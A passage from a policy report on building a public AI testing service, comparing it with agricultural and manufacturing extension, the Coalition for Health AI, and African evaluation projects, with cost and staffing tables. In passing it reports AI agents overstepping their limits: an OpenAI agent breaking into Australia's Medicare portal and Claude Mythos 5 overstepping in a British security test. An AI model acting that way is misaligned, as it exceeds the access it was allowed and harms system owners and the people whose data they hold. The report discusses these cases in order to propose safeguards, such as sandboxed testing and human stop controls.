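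An agent could therefore owe part of his salary to a private lobby whose members were mostly the more prosperous farmers. In *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (1953), the political scientist Grant McConnell traced a shift from farm movements that spoke for common people as a whole to a centralized structure of power. The Agriculture Department ended the formal tie in 1954, when Secretary Ezra Taft Benson barred extension staff from recruiting for farm organizations or taking money from them.

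Farmers kept much of their influence anyway. In *Land-Grant Universities and Extension into the 21st Century* (2001), McDowell, an extension economist, argues that they had taken extension "hostage". His main evidence is how the service divided its professional staff.

| Share of extension's professional staff | 1973 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and natural resources | 38% | 44% | 46% | 47% |
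| Home economics | 21% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Youth programmes (4-H) | 32% | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| Community and rural development | 9% | 7% | 6% | 7% |

About 2% of Americans farmed in 1992. Judging agriculture's share of extension against that figure is harsh, since Congress created extension largely for agriculture, which feeds everyone. The trend is harder to defend, because agriculture's share rose while the number of farmers fell. In 1991 the trade magazine *Hoard's Dairyman* complained that states had cut their dairy specialists by 33% in a decade. A state extension leader disputed the figure, but McDowell points out that the number of dairy farms had fallen by 37% over roughly the same period. On those numbers, there were about 6% more specialists per dairy farm than before.

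McDowell's explanation is that a public service needs supporters for its budget. It can count on clients who gain from its help, know where the help came from, are easy to find, and can lobby at a cost below what the help is worth to them. Farmers meet all these conditions. A soil test for one farm also earns more gratitude than a bulletin that helps thousands of people a little, so agents drifted toward personal service on demand. An extension leader in Virginia told McDowell that agricultural agents there did not know what they would do each day until they got their phone messages.

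This difficulty would be worse for an AI testing service, because the people who benefit most from it are the least likely to defend it. A hospital director whose triage tool the service repaired knows that it helped and may know a legislator, but a family that gets the right answer about food aid from a chatbot will never learn that anyone tested it.

Virginia also tried to widen extension's clientele. In 1967 Virginia Tech, the state's main land-grant university, created an extension division that drew on all its colleges. Farm interests objected, and the legislature began to scrutinize the division's work around 1978. According to McDowell, the Farm Bureau and its allies visited an incoming university president before he had moved to the campus and told him that their support depended on returning extension to the college of agriculture. He made the move in 1989. In 1995 the legislature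 instructed extension to put its original mission first, "especially agriculture at the local level". The agriculture dean confirmed that agricultural agents had suggested this language, hoping to gain from cuts to other programmes.

McDowell's cases come mostly from Virginia, his own state, and he admits he was wrong to predict in 1991 that extension would nearly collapse within ten years. But Virginia's experience is relevant to the National Science Foundation's plan to have its AI hubs work through Cooperative Extension where possible. Testers in extension offices who served clinics and charities would compete for money with extension's longstanding, well-organized clients.

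Jim Hightower's 1972 report *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* charged that land-grant universities spent public money on machines and chemicals for agribusiness and neglected small farmers, farmworkers and rural towns. The tomatoes in the title were varieties bred to survive mechanical harvesting. Defenders of the research could reply that it made food cheaper. Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler had estimated in 1970 that the tomato harvester saved enough to compensate the workers it displaced and still leave a large surplus. The workers did not receive that compensation, so Hightower could be right about whom the harvester served even if it passed a cost-benefit test.

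McDowell accepts that companies have too much control over research, but doubts that chemical companies' influence explains the agents' behaviour. Many agents became angry at the suggestion that organic methods might work just as well. He attributes this to years of identifying with their farming clients. If he is right, banning corporate money would not have made the agents objective.

### Service to Black farmers

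Black farmers in the South could not have captured extension, because its leaders barely treated them as clients. Congress had supported land-grant colleges for Black students since 1890, but the Smith-Lever Act let each state's legislature choose which college would run extension, and Southern legislatures chose the white colleges. Thomas Campbell, a Black agent, had begun work from Tuskegee in Alabama in 1906, before the act passed. But there were too few Black agents, they usually earned less than white agents, and they worked in separate branches under white directors. Alfred True's official history, *A History of Agricultural Extension Work in the United States, 1785–1923*, lists work among Black farmers separately from the work of county agents in its table of contents.

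In 1965 the US Commission on Civil Rights reported that extension still gave Black farmers separate and inferior service. North Carolina merged its white and Black extension branches that year but went on paying many Black agents less. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not lawfully continue pay gaps left over from segregation. The Court also let the state keep supporting youth clubs that remained all white or all Black, reasoning that membership was now voluntary. Congress gave the Black land-grant universities a regular extension programme in 1977. These corrections have been partial. The federal government estimated in 2023 that 16 states had underfunded their Black land-grant universities by more than $12 billion over three decades, an estimate that covers all the universities' work, not only extension.

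An AI evaluation service could exclude people through rules that look neutral. If it accepted applications in order of arrival, asked each applicant to name a technical contact, and tested only in English, well-staffed suburban counties would take all the test slots early in the year. The service should therefore publish the number of tests per eligible organization, broken down by the income, race and language of the people each organization serves.

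### Fee targets

Charging for help can change whom a service helps, even when its mission stays the same. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers overseen by NIST, advises smaller American manufacturers on matters such as quality and costs. For many years the law limited the federal share of an established center's budget to one-third, so a center had to raise two dollars from its state, partners and client fees for every federal dollar. Supporters of raising the limit argued that the search for matching money drew centers toward larger firms and away from small and rural ones. The centers had an interest in that argument, but the incentive they described is easy to calculate. In January 2017 Congress raised the limit to one-half, which cut the required match to one dollar.

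A hypothetical AI evaluation service has five testers, who together have 130 two-week slots a year. A small clinic takes one slot and pays $1,000. A hospital group takes three slots and pays $20,000.

| Annual fee target | Hospital groups served | Small clinics served |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 130 |
| $400,000 | 16 | 82 |
| $800,000 | 40 | 10 |

These are the largest numbers of small clinics the service can help while meeting each target. Doubling the target cuts the number by nearly nine-tenths, although nobody has decided to abandon small clinics. The health IT centers drifted in a similar direction when their grants ran out.

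Fees from large clients can also help small clients, if the fees are high enough. At $200,000 a year per tester, three slots cost the service about $23,000, so with a $20,000 fee the public subsidizes the hospital group. A $40,000 fee would leave a surplus of nearly $17,000, enough to hire extra help for two more small clinics. The service should charge large clients more than their tests cost and spend the surplus on added capacity for small ones. Large clients that refuse to pay that much can go to a private tester.

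### Free tools from AI companies

AI companies have begun to offer governments free use of their models for cybersecurity. In June 2026 Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to join a cyber defense group of up to 100 members. It offered $100,000 in credits to try Mythos, a model meant to find security weaknesses automatically, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). On 4 September the Center for Internet Security, which runs the MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reports that state, local, tribal and territorial governments and operators of critical infrastructure will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm weaknesses, decide which to fix first, and help with repairs.

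Both offers are for testing governments' computer systems with AI. Neither includes tests of the AI itself, so the county could not use either to find out whether its benefits chatbot gets income limits wrong. But they could do real good, because one overworked employee with a capable model may find security flaws that nobody would otherwise have looked for. In a 2024 survey cited by StateScoop, 80% of local respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees, and 35% of local governments met a benchmark for security practices, compared with 46% of states.

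If all 100 members of Anthropic's group received the full $100,000, the credits would be worth $10 million at list price, about what CISA cut from the Center for Internet Security's funding in March 2025. The federal money could pay for analysts, a phone line or any company's software, but the credits can buy only Anthropic's services. Staff who spend a year writing instructions and scripts for one model will find it easier to stay with it when the credits run out. A state that uses up its $100,000 in the first year must then find another $100,000 for the second, half the cost of one tester.

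The terms of such programmes often give users little protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) collects the published terms of the research grants and credits used by African evaluation projects. None of the programmes renewed automatically, and no commercial programme made public its rules on what researchers could publish. Those programmes were for researchers, so governments may get better terms. StateScoop's account of the OpenAI pilot gives no price, end date or publication policy.

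The pilot could also put the Center for Internet Security, OpenAI's partner in it, in an awkward position. If an OpenAI agent broke into an American county's systems, as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, the county might call the MS-ISAC, which is part of the Center. Even if the staff handled the call well, the county would have reason to ask who was paying for the tools, and whether other members would be warned as quickly as they would be about another company's agent.

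### The Coalition for Health AI

American healthcare nearly built a national AI testing network with large technology companies among its sponsors. In late 2023, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed that "assurance labs" test AI products before hospitals bought them. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the labs should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors they tested (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). CHAI itself had more than 3,000 members, including technology companies, hospitals and patient advocates.

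Critics thought established companies would use the labs to keep competitors out. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports that four Republican members of Congress later asked the health department to withdraw its support for the model. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups, made a similar complaint about Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Two federal officials who had nonvoting seats on CHAI's board resigned in July 2024.

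Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the most detailed account of what happened next. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organizations met to discuss the labs and were still asking who would pay for tests and how hospitals with little funding would see the results. The plan collapsed early in 2025, though CHAI did not announce its change of direction until June. CHAI turned to recommending companies that help hospitals monitor the AI they already use.

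The fiercest attack on CHAI came after it had already dropped the labs, so the attack cannot have ended them. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration, Marty Makary, accused it of being a "quasi-regulatory" body. O'Neill also called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

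None of this proves that CHAI was captured. The national network never operated, so there is no record of labs favouring a member's product, and many of the critics had commercial or political interests of their own. CHAI's funding is a better reason for concern. Fierce Healthcare found that some startups had agreed to share revenue with CHAI, on undisclosed terms, instead of paying a membership fee. An organization should not recommend a company to hospitals if it receives a share of that company's revenue.

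The change of direction may also illustrate how large clients can steer a service without trying to. Anderson recalled talking to one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. After similar talks with others, CHAI concluded that members cared more about monitoring tools after adoption than about testing them before purchase. That may be true of hospitals with many tools, but a rural hospital about to buy its first one has more use for a test before it signs, and fewer people to send to meetings. Anderson says CHAI was following its members' needs. CHAI has since partnered with the national association of community health centers, so it has not simply abandoned smaller providers.

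CHAI remains active. Its slides from January 2026 describe a public registry of "model cards", on which vendors disclose information about their products. In July it began an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). A month later it formed a group to write cybersecurity playbooks (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The labs were supposed to supply some of the proof that the industry's tools work, and in an interview published on 2 December, Anderson described the lack of such proof as the industry's biggest obstacle (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026).

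### Who controls a shared test

A client can take part in an evaluation and still have little say over it. Adan and colleagues distinguish participation from control using a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into *design authority*, the right to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers, and *infrastructure authority*, control over what the test needs, including computers, data, money and access to the model. Access covers how long an evaluator gets these resources and on what terms. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and fits the place where people will use the system. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose a target, publish the results and repeat the work without someone else's approval.

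Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and sorted them by who held each kind of authority. A fourth arrangement appeared only in joint tests by national AI institutes. The last column applies their categories to the county's chatbot.

| Arrangement | African projects | What a county might experience |
|---|---|---|
| *Extractive collaboration*: outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design | 4 | It supplies leaflets and staff time, and a vendor runs the test and keeps the data |
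| *Dependent innovation*: the evaluator controls only the design | 5 | It writes good questions but can run them only while free credits last |
| *Constrained independence*: the evaluator controls the design and at least part of the infrastructure | 3 | It owns its tests and pays for access, but can't afford many |
| *Execution without design*: the evaluator runs tests that others designed | None | Its staff run a standard test that omits the state's benefit rules |

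Only two projects were highly independent, and neither needed much equipment. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition in two African languages with about 20 hours of foundation-funded processor time. South African researchers built a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets with university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. By contrast, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Spain designed and ran. That study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of computers does not explain why the hospitals did not do more.

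The three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, involved ten institutes. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three and ran models in each. For the July test, Kenya's institute built ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform and scored by its own rules. Of the four non-lead institutes that helped design the test, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. Automated scores differed from human reviewers' scores most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring.

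Poverty alone does not explain this pattern, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. Both countries may have preferred to specialize in other work, and the published reports may omit some of their work. The link between infrastructure and independence is also partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They treat a foundation grant as something the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. But a funder can also exert influence through the next grant, as agricultural extension illustrates.

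The framework applies only partly to local clients. A national institute may need to run its own tests, but a county asks an extension service for help because it can't. Most counties would gain nothing from having their own computers and testing platform, but would benefit from choosing some of the harms to test for, receiving the test questions and logs, and being free to have another tester repeat the work. Fifty counties could also share infrastructure authority through a contract that gives their association the tests if the service closes.

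PAAI fits the service itself more closely. The service can be independent of its clients' vendors and still depend on an AI developer for access. If that developer can end access after an unwelcome finding, the service has about as much control as the African projects that relied on credits.

### Safeguards

Mixed funding protects a service from capture only when the funders want different things. In 1997 extension got 49% of its money from states, 24% from the federal government, 21% from counties, and the rest from grants and contracts. McDowell credits this mixture with letting agents criticize federal and state policy, and both White House budget officials and Midwestern governors complained that they could not control the service. But farmers had influence at every level of government, so the mixture gave little protection against them. If a state, a hospital association and an AI developer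 funded an AI service, the association and the developer might both prefer favorable evaluations. The service should limit the share that any one private funder can provide. A donation like the $30 million behind New York's center could be paid in full at the start, which would give the donor less continuing influence than a yearly grant.

The service should publish its conflicts of interest, which costs little. The disclosures should include donated credits at their list price, fees by size of client, and recent jobs staff have held with AI vendors. Fierce Healthcare's article on CHAI, for example, discloses that its reporter accepted a job at a healthcare AI company after reporting had begun. Readers can take that into account, but a county with only one tester available can't do much with a disclosure, so the service should also bar staff from testing products in which they have a financial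 interest.

Seats on the board can make capture worse if they go to the most enthusiastic clients. The service should reserve some for small organizations and for people affected by the systems, such as benefit recipients, and pay them for their time. This may also bring political allies. Environmental groups helped to win federal money for research on reducing pesticide use in the early 1970s, but McDowell knows of no concerted effort by extension to report the results to them or give them an advisory role. Extension thus lost a chance to gain support from people who did not farm. But a board meets only a few times a year, while clients call every day. A rule that reserves most testing slots for small clients would probably do more to limit capture than any board seat.

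Using several model suppliers protects the quality of tests as well as the service's independence. If the clinics' instruction-sheet tool and the AI judge that scores it use the same model, both may confuse weekly and daily doses, and the judge will miss the error. A judge that uses another developer's model is more likely to catch it, though models from different companies can share faults. The service can write its tests in software that works with many models, such as Britain's Inspect, and keep enough cash to pay for a full round of tests at list price. Once a year it should run that round without donated tools to find out whether it can work without them.

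An AI service must have the freedom to publish written into its contract with a developer before it accepts any credits. In 1998 the Virginia Farm Bureau asked to read a Virginia Tech study of pollution from dairy and poultry farms before publication, and its lobbyist suggested that the Bureau review all the department's policy publications for extension. The department refused, but the researchers were nervous enough to arrange extra reviews and seminars, which delayed the study by about six months. An AI service could give a developer ten working days to point out factual errors, with no power to veto or postpone a report, and keep clients' names confidential as usual. If the developer won't agree, the service should pay for access under ordinary commercial terms, after checking that those terms allow it to publish test results.

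## Staff, current knowledge and stable funding

Rules against capture are little use to a service that cannot hire testers, keep their knowledge up to date, or be sure of paying them next year. Agricultural extension handles the first two problems by dividing the work between county agents and university specialists. The agents are generalists, because they may get questions about cattle, apple blight and a farm's taxes on the same day. Each specialist covers one subject for the whole state, trains the agents, and takes the questions they cannot answer.

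An AI service could divide its work like this:

| Stage | Agent | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before a test | Visits the client, agrees the scope, collects local rules and past complaints | Supplies the standard list of harms and the shared questions |
| During a test | Runs the questions and tries attacks with the client's staff | Takes over unfamiliar failures and unusual products |
| After a test | Helps with repairs and repeats the test | Reports model faults to the developer and adds new cases to the shared tests |
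| When a model changes | Calls the affected clients and reruns their local questions | Tests the new version first and tells agents which answers changed |

The last row matters more in AI than in farming because a county's soil changes slowly, while a vendor can replace a model overnight. Suppose 20 relevant model updates appear in a year and each takes a day to study. Three agents studying them separately would spend 60 working days, enough for six two-week tests, while one specialist would spend 20. The service would also need a register of which products each client uses and which model is inside each product, so that the specialist's warnings reach the affected clients.

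Manufacturing extension also works from small local offices. NIST counts nearly 1,400 advisers at more than 450 locations, or about three per location. NIST's *Manufacturing Extension Partnership Center State Competition* requires centers to budget for two network meetings a year, each lasting three or four days. AI testers would need to learn more often, and half a day of study a week would take a tenth of their time.

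### What $1 million can employ

Nobody publishes a pay scale for AI extension agents, so this report uses pay for the closest occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay in May 2024 was $124,910 for information security analysts and $102,610 for software testers. Benefits make up about 38% of state and local government compensation costs. The 25% for overheads is an assumption.

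| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| One specialist's salary | $124,910 |
| Three agents' salaries | $307,830 |
| Benefits | $265,000 |
| Management, rent and university overheads, at 25% of the above | $174,000 |
| Left for travel and access to models | $128,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

The figures for manufacturing extension are similar. It receives $175 million a year in federal money and an equal match from other sources, which comes to about $250,000 for each of its 1,400 advisers, or four advisers per million dollars. This is only a rough check, since NIST's own office uses some of the federal money and some advisers may be part-time. Still, the earlier assumption of five testers for an AI-Ready America hub looks slightly optimistic.

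After holidays, training and illness, an agent might have 40 weeks a year for clients, or 1,500 hours. At 75 hours per test, three agents could test 60 systems a year if the hub dropped all its other duties. If every tested client then gets a monthly rerun that takes an agent one hour, the first year's 60 clients use 720 hours of the second year, leaving time for 50 new tests that year and 42 in the third. A hub that continues these reruns will take fewer new clients each year unless its budget grows or reruns take less time.

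### How ready extension's own staff are

NSF wants its hubs to work through Cooperative Extension where they can, so existing agents might make some of the visits. The Extension Foundation, a nonprofit that serves the extension system, studied the system's leaders in 2025 and added the views of working staff in February 2026. The *2026 Extension Foundation National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines the two.

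The 2025 survey went to all 112 land-grant universities and drew 47 responses from 29 states, two-thirds of them from people in leadership positions. Of the respondents, 73% described their leaders' outlook on AI as enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic. But 91% said their institution had created no new staff or faculty roles for AI, and 52% were unsure where its AI policies were heading. In focus groups with 106 people from 41 universities, participants said staff mostly teach themselves or learn from colleagues. In further workshops, 175 people from 66 universities made training a priority.

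Forty-seven answers are too few to describe the whole system. People who reply to a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the actual situation may be worse.

Staff at the February 2026 conference were less hopeful about AI than their leaders. They described it as another duty on top of a full workload and said they often spent the time it saved checking what it wrote. Some objected to the energy and water that data centers use. An extension agent with these views might make a good tester, since a large part of testing is checking fluent text for errors, but would need paid time to learn the rest of the work.

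The study covered AI use in extension's own work, so it has little direct bearing on testing other people's systems. However, Weibe and colleagues recommend audits and red-teaming of AI-generated content. Extension could start by testing ExtensionBot, the Extension Foundation's AI tool for finding information. Agents already know the subject matter, and they would find the faults in their own service's product before criticizing anyone else's.

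### Students, secondments and volunteers

Students are an obvious source of extra labour, as at the Cornell clinic and in the factory energy audits. Pennsylvania put $13 million into student research for manufacturers in each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to Graham and Hujber. If ten students each gave an AI service ten hours a week for a 14-week semester, and spent 30 of those 140 hours in training, they would supply 1,100 hours of work, nearly enough for 15 tests at an agent's pace. If they worked half as fast as an agent, and a supervisor spent an hour a week on each of them, the net gain would be about five tests.

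A student who understands a clinic's software can leave at the end of the semester before the vendor fixes it, so somebody who has never met the client has to retest it. Students should therefore get work they can finish within a term, such as inventing attacks or writing test questions in a language they speak, while an extension agent stays responsible for the client.

A *secondment*, in which another employer lends a member of staff, could bring in someone with recent experience at a national institute or a large hospital. If newcomers need six weeks to learn the job, that takes up almost a quarter of a six-month secondment and about an eighth of a one-year secondment. A secondee from an AI vendor would return to that vendor, so they shouldn't see reports about its competitors.

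An AI service should not rely on volunteers for monthly reruns of evaluations, but they are better suited to rare emergencies. Michigan has had a corps of volunteer cybersecurity experts since 2013, and an AI service could keep a similar list of people to call after a serious incident. But volunteers have jobs, and they may be unavailable if a fault in a widely used model affects their own employers on the same day.

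### How much testing AI agents can do

AI agents could add more capacity than any of these groups, because they can write hundreds of questions, then run them and sort the answers overnight. The next table divides the 75 hours of a typical test into steps. The hours are invented, but the pattern is probably roughly right.

| Step | Hours without AI agents | Hours with them | What a person still does |
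|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, scope and access | 8 | 8 | Agrees limits with the client and vendor |
| Choosing harms | 6 | 6 | Listens to caseworkers and residents |
| Writing tests | 15 | 5 | Checks expected answers against current rules |
| Automated runs | 6 | 1 | Looks into odd results |
| Red-teaming | 15 | 8 | Follows up surprises and tries new ideas |
| Scoring | 10 | 4 | Confirms failures and judges how serious they are |
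| Report | 5 | 3 | Decides which findings matter most |
| Repairs and retest | 10 | 10 | Gets the client and vendor to act |
| Total | 75 | 45 | |

On these figures, the hub's three agents could do 100 tests in their first year instead of 60. Even if AI took over all the writing, running, red-teaming, scoring and reporting, each test would still need 24 hours with the client, and the hub could do fewer than 190 that year. The client's own staff would spend almost as much time as before. Automating the reruns is a better option. If software cut each monthly rerun from an hour to 15 minutes, the hub would have time for 55 new tests in its third year instead of 42, even if each new test still took 75 hours.

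Complete automation would be risky for now. AI agents saved a lot of manual work in the Singapore government's trial of automated chatbot testing, but they made some errors. An AI red-teamer might also keep to familiar attacks, which vendors already block, or bury an important finding, such as a wrong income limit, deep in its report. Models tend to favour their own output, which is a reason not to have one model both write a test and judge its quality.

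Much of a county's test is routine, though, and a model can save an employee time without being as good as the employee. A tester who discards 100 of a model's 500 draft questions still has 400 that they didn't have to type.

The expected answers need more care than the questions. If an AI agent takes the answers from the county's leaflets, and one leaflet has last year's income limit, the chatbot will give the old limit and the test will count it as correct. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the result look more certain without fixing the error. Somebody has to know that the limit changed, or know whom to ask.

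Testing agents can also cause incidents, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it overstepped in the British security test. An agent told to extract private data from a county's chatbot might go on to access the real case files. The service should run such agents on a copy of the system, with invented records and no working passwords, and a person should be able to stop them.

### The manufacturing network's two bad years

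Good testers will not stay long at a service that may soon close. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has existed since 1988 and has strong support in both parties, but it still nearly lost its federal funding.

On 1 April 2025 NIST told ten centers that it would not renew their funding. It wanted to move money and staff to technologies such as AI and quantum information science. Schoenberger reported in *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Regain Funding, for Now* that manufacturers protested and that two weeks later NIST agreed to fund the centers through the end of the fiscal year. He also noted that some manufacturers had accused the programme of wasting public money.

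In a letter, 29 senators described what happened next (Office of Senator Peters, 2025). In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the programme "outdated". Three weeks later NIST told 11 centers that their new awards came with conditions, including a plan to close the following year. Until they signed revised agreements, they could spend only a twelfth of the money. Several tried to sign, but by mid-December NIST had not approved any. In October it told the programme's federal employees that it was eliminating their jobs. In November it promised five states one more year.

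The letter's signers were all Democrats or independents who caucus with them, but other accounts support its main points. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* quotes NIST's October letter on ending the programme and reports that centers were laying off staff while they waited for payments. The centers' trade association estimated that about 90% had frozen hiring or cut staff. The association has an interest in the outcome, and its figure doesn't separate hiring freezes from staff cuts, but even a freeze damages a service whose main asset is its people.

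Congress then gave the programme $175 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before, and barred NIST from reducing the number of active centers or restructuring the network, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Defend American Manufacturing Act*. The money still arrived late. IndustryWeek's *8 States Return to Manufacturing Partnership Map* (2026) reports that eight states whose agreements were due on 1 January did not receive them until February or March, and were temporarily missing from NIST's map of the network. Alaska and California had no center. In July, 13 centers were again waiting for funding, according to Putre's *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* (2026).

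NIST held two competitions for operators in 2026, one for eight centers and one for 14. The second offered $46.5 million for the first year. In September NIST (2026) awarded a little over $30 million for centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico, two fewer centers than it had advertised. That total is too small to include the $15.6 million it had planned for California.

Ohio got a center back after NIST suspended funding there during a long audit. Federal auditors found that the state's development department had not reported accurate financial results. A manufacturers' association will now run the program, with about $12.2 million of activity a year, according to The Vindicator's *OMA gets its chance to help manufacturers* (2026). The suspension may well have been right, but it made Ohio's manufacturers suffer for the mistakes of an office most of them had never dealt with.

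In its competition notice, NIST asks the new centers to concentrate on robotics, AI and other advanced technology, and to move away from "day-to-day activities" such as lean manufacturing, which cuts waste from production. Carrie Hines, who leads the trade association, had told IndustryWeek that a plant often needs those ordinary improvements before it can use AI. An AI testing service could come under similar pressure to stop testing county chatbots and turn to more fashionable systems.

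In early December 2026 the network is open, but its funding is uncertain. The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 would end that funding, while the House bill would keep it at $175 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation explains that a stopgap law holds spending at the 2026 level until 11 December. The president's budget would also raise funding for CAISI, the federal AI testing center, from $11 million to $28 million. An administration can spend more on testing AI while cutting the service that visits small firms, so a local AI service should not expect its focus on AI to protect its funding.

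### What continuity costs

The table prices the main safeguards for a hub that spends $1 million a year, or $83,000 a month.

| Safeguard | Best protection against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' money paid in advance | A new government's refusal to renew | $3 million in the first budget, and less power to remove a bad operator |
| A state share of one-half | Loss of federal money | $500,000 a year, which poorer states may not find |
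| Membership fees | Dependence on any government | $4,000 a year from each of 250 members |
| A host university | Late payments and short gaps | Overheads, and competition with the university's other priorities |
| A three-month reserve | Late payments | $250,000 once, about one adviser for a year |

Multi-year awards protect a service only if the funding is committed for the full term. NIST's awards nominally last five years, but NIST commits funds only for the first year and can end an award that no longer fits its priorities. For example, according to MATR's *Manufacturing extension at Montana State awarded $840,000* (2026), Montana State University's center received that sum in October to continue its work. NIST had advertised the same amount for one year.

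State funding has been more reliable. MAGNET, a center in northeast Ohio, expected to survive the loss of federal funds because Ohio also pays for its work, though it would reach fewer firms. But IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* (2026) points out that states often release their share only once the federal contract is in place. A late federal contract can therefore delay both federal and state money. A state that wants to protect its AI service should sign a separate contract with its own payment dates. NIST's rules also prevent centers from carrying surplus matching money into the next year, so a state cannot contribute extra in a good year to make up for a bad one.

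Fees can count toward the match, which is partly why Maine's manufacturing center charges them, according to *Key manufacturing resource in Maine could lose all federal funding* (2025). Fees would be harder to collect for AI tests. With 250 members and 60 tests a year, most members would pay $4,000 in a year without having a system tested. The poorest members would leave first, as they may have done when the MS-ISAC began to charge.

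Legislation can also shorten the gaps. The bipartisan Senate bill that Schiff's office summarizes would give the Commerce Department 30 days to open a competition after it cancels an operator's contract, up to 90 days to take applications, and another 30 to choose a winner. Even if the department met every deadline, a state could go five months without an operator. A hub's staff would cost about $290,000 in that time, more than the three-month reserve would cover. Federal grant rules generally don't let a recipient save grant money for such a gap, so the reserve would have to come from a state, a foundation or fees. The service would have to start building it in a year when funding is good.

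## Whether the benefits justify the cost

A service is worth protecting from funding gaps only if it does enough good to justify its budget. Economists have estimated the returns to agricultural research and extension since the 1950s, and to manufacturing extension since the 1990s. Most of the estimates are favourable, but they vary so much that supporters and opponents of a new service could each cite a credible one.

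### Returns to farm extension

*Research returns redux* (Alston, Marra and colleagues, 2000) is the largest collection of estimates, covering 292 studies of agricultural research and extension. Most of these studies report an *internal rate of return*, the yearly interest a bank would have to pay on the money spent to yield the same benefits. The 80 estimates for extension alone averaged 85% a year, with a median of 63% and a range from 0% to 636%. The 628 estimates for research and extension together had a median of 37%.

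Returns this high are hard to believe once they compound. The United States spent $1.21 billion on public agricultural research and development in 1980. Alston and colleagues calculate that at a return of 50% a year, the benefits would have been worth $6 trillion by 2000, or 70 years of the country's agricultural output. At 8%, they would have been worth $6 billion, which is "more plausible and still a good investment".

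Several common shortcuts inflate the estimates. Many studies credit local public spending with all of an industry's productivity growth, although private companies and researchers in other states also contributed. Some evaluators choose projects they already know to be successful. Statistical studies that allow too few years for the benefits to arrive tend to overestimate the early benefits.

A more recent American estimate is higher still. Jin and Huffman (2016), in *Measuring Public Agricultural Research and Extension and Estimating their Impacts on Agricultural Productivity*, used state-level data on farm productivity and estimated annual returns of 67% for research and over 100% for extension, allowing for delays and for discoveries that spread across state lines. They counted only extension's work on agriculture and natural resources, which made up 55% of its activity between 1977 and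 1992. Excluding work that does not raise crop yields, such as youth clubs, is reasonable, but it means that the figure is not a return on extension's whole budget.

The way agents choose whom to help also makes the benefits of extension hard to measure. *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004) explains that agents with too many farmers to visit tend to choose larger, richer and more innovative ones, while the farmers keenest on information seek out the agents. Farmers who get visits would therefore often do better than their neighbours even if the advice were useless. *The Economic Impact of Agricultural Extension* (Birkhaeuser, Evenson and Feder) reviewed 47 studies from 17 countries and another that covered 24 developing countries. Most found benefits. The studies that measured how much extension a region received, rather than which farmers had contact with an agent, were the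 least open to this bias and the most consistent in finding an effect. That is fairly good evidence that extension can work, although governments may also send more agents to promising regions.

Extension does not always work. The World Bank supported Kenya's extension service from 1982, with regular training for agents and scheduled visits to farmers. Gautam evaluated it for the Bank in *Agricultural Extension* (2000) and could not establish a significant effect on farming or a positive rate of return. Farmers probably benefited in the first few years, but the gains seem to have been short-lived. Anderson and Feder note that extension usually achieves most when a technology is new and few people understand it. An AI testing service might also find its easiest improvements in its first year or two, though model updates would keep introducing new faults for it to find.

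### Four studies of manufacturing extension

Evaluations of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership are more useful for judging an AI service, because the partnership's clients are organizations and its advisers work on each one's problems. Three of the four main studies compare its clients with plants it did not serve. To do this, researchers have to match the partnership's client records to the Census Bureau's production data, mostly by name and address. A client whose records do not match appears in the data as an unserved plant, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

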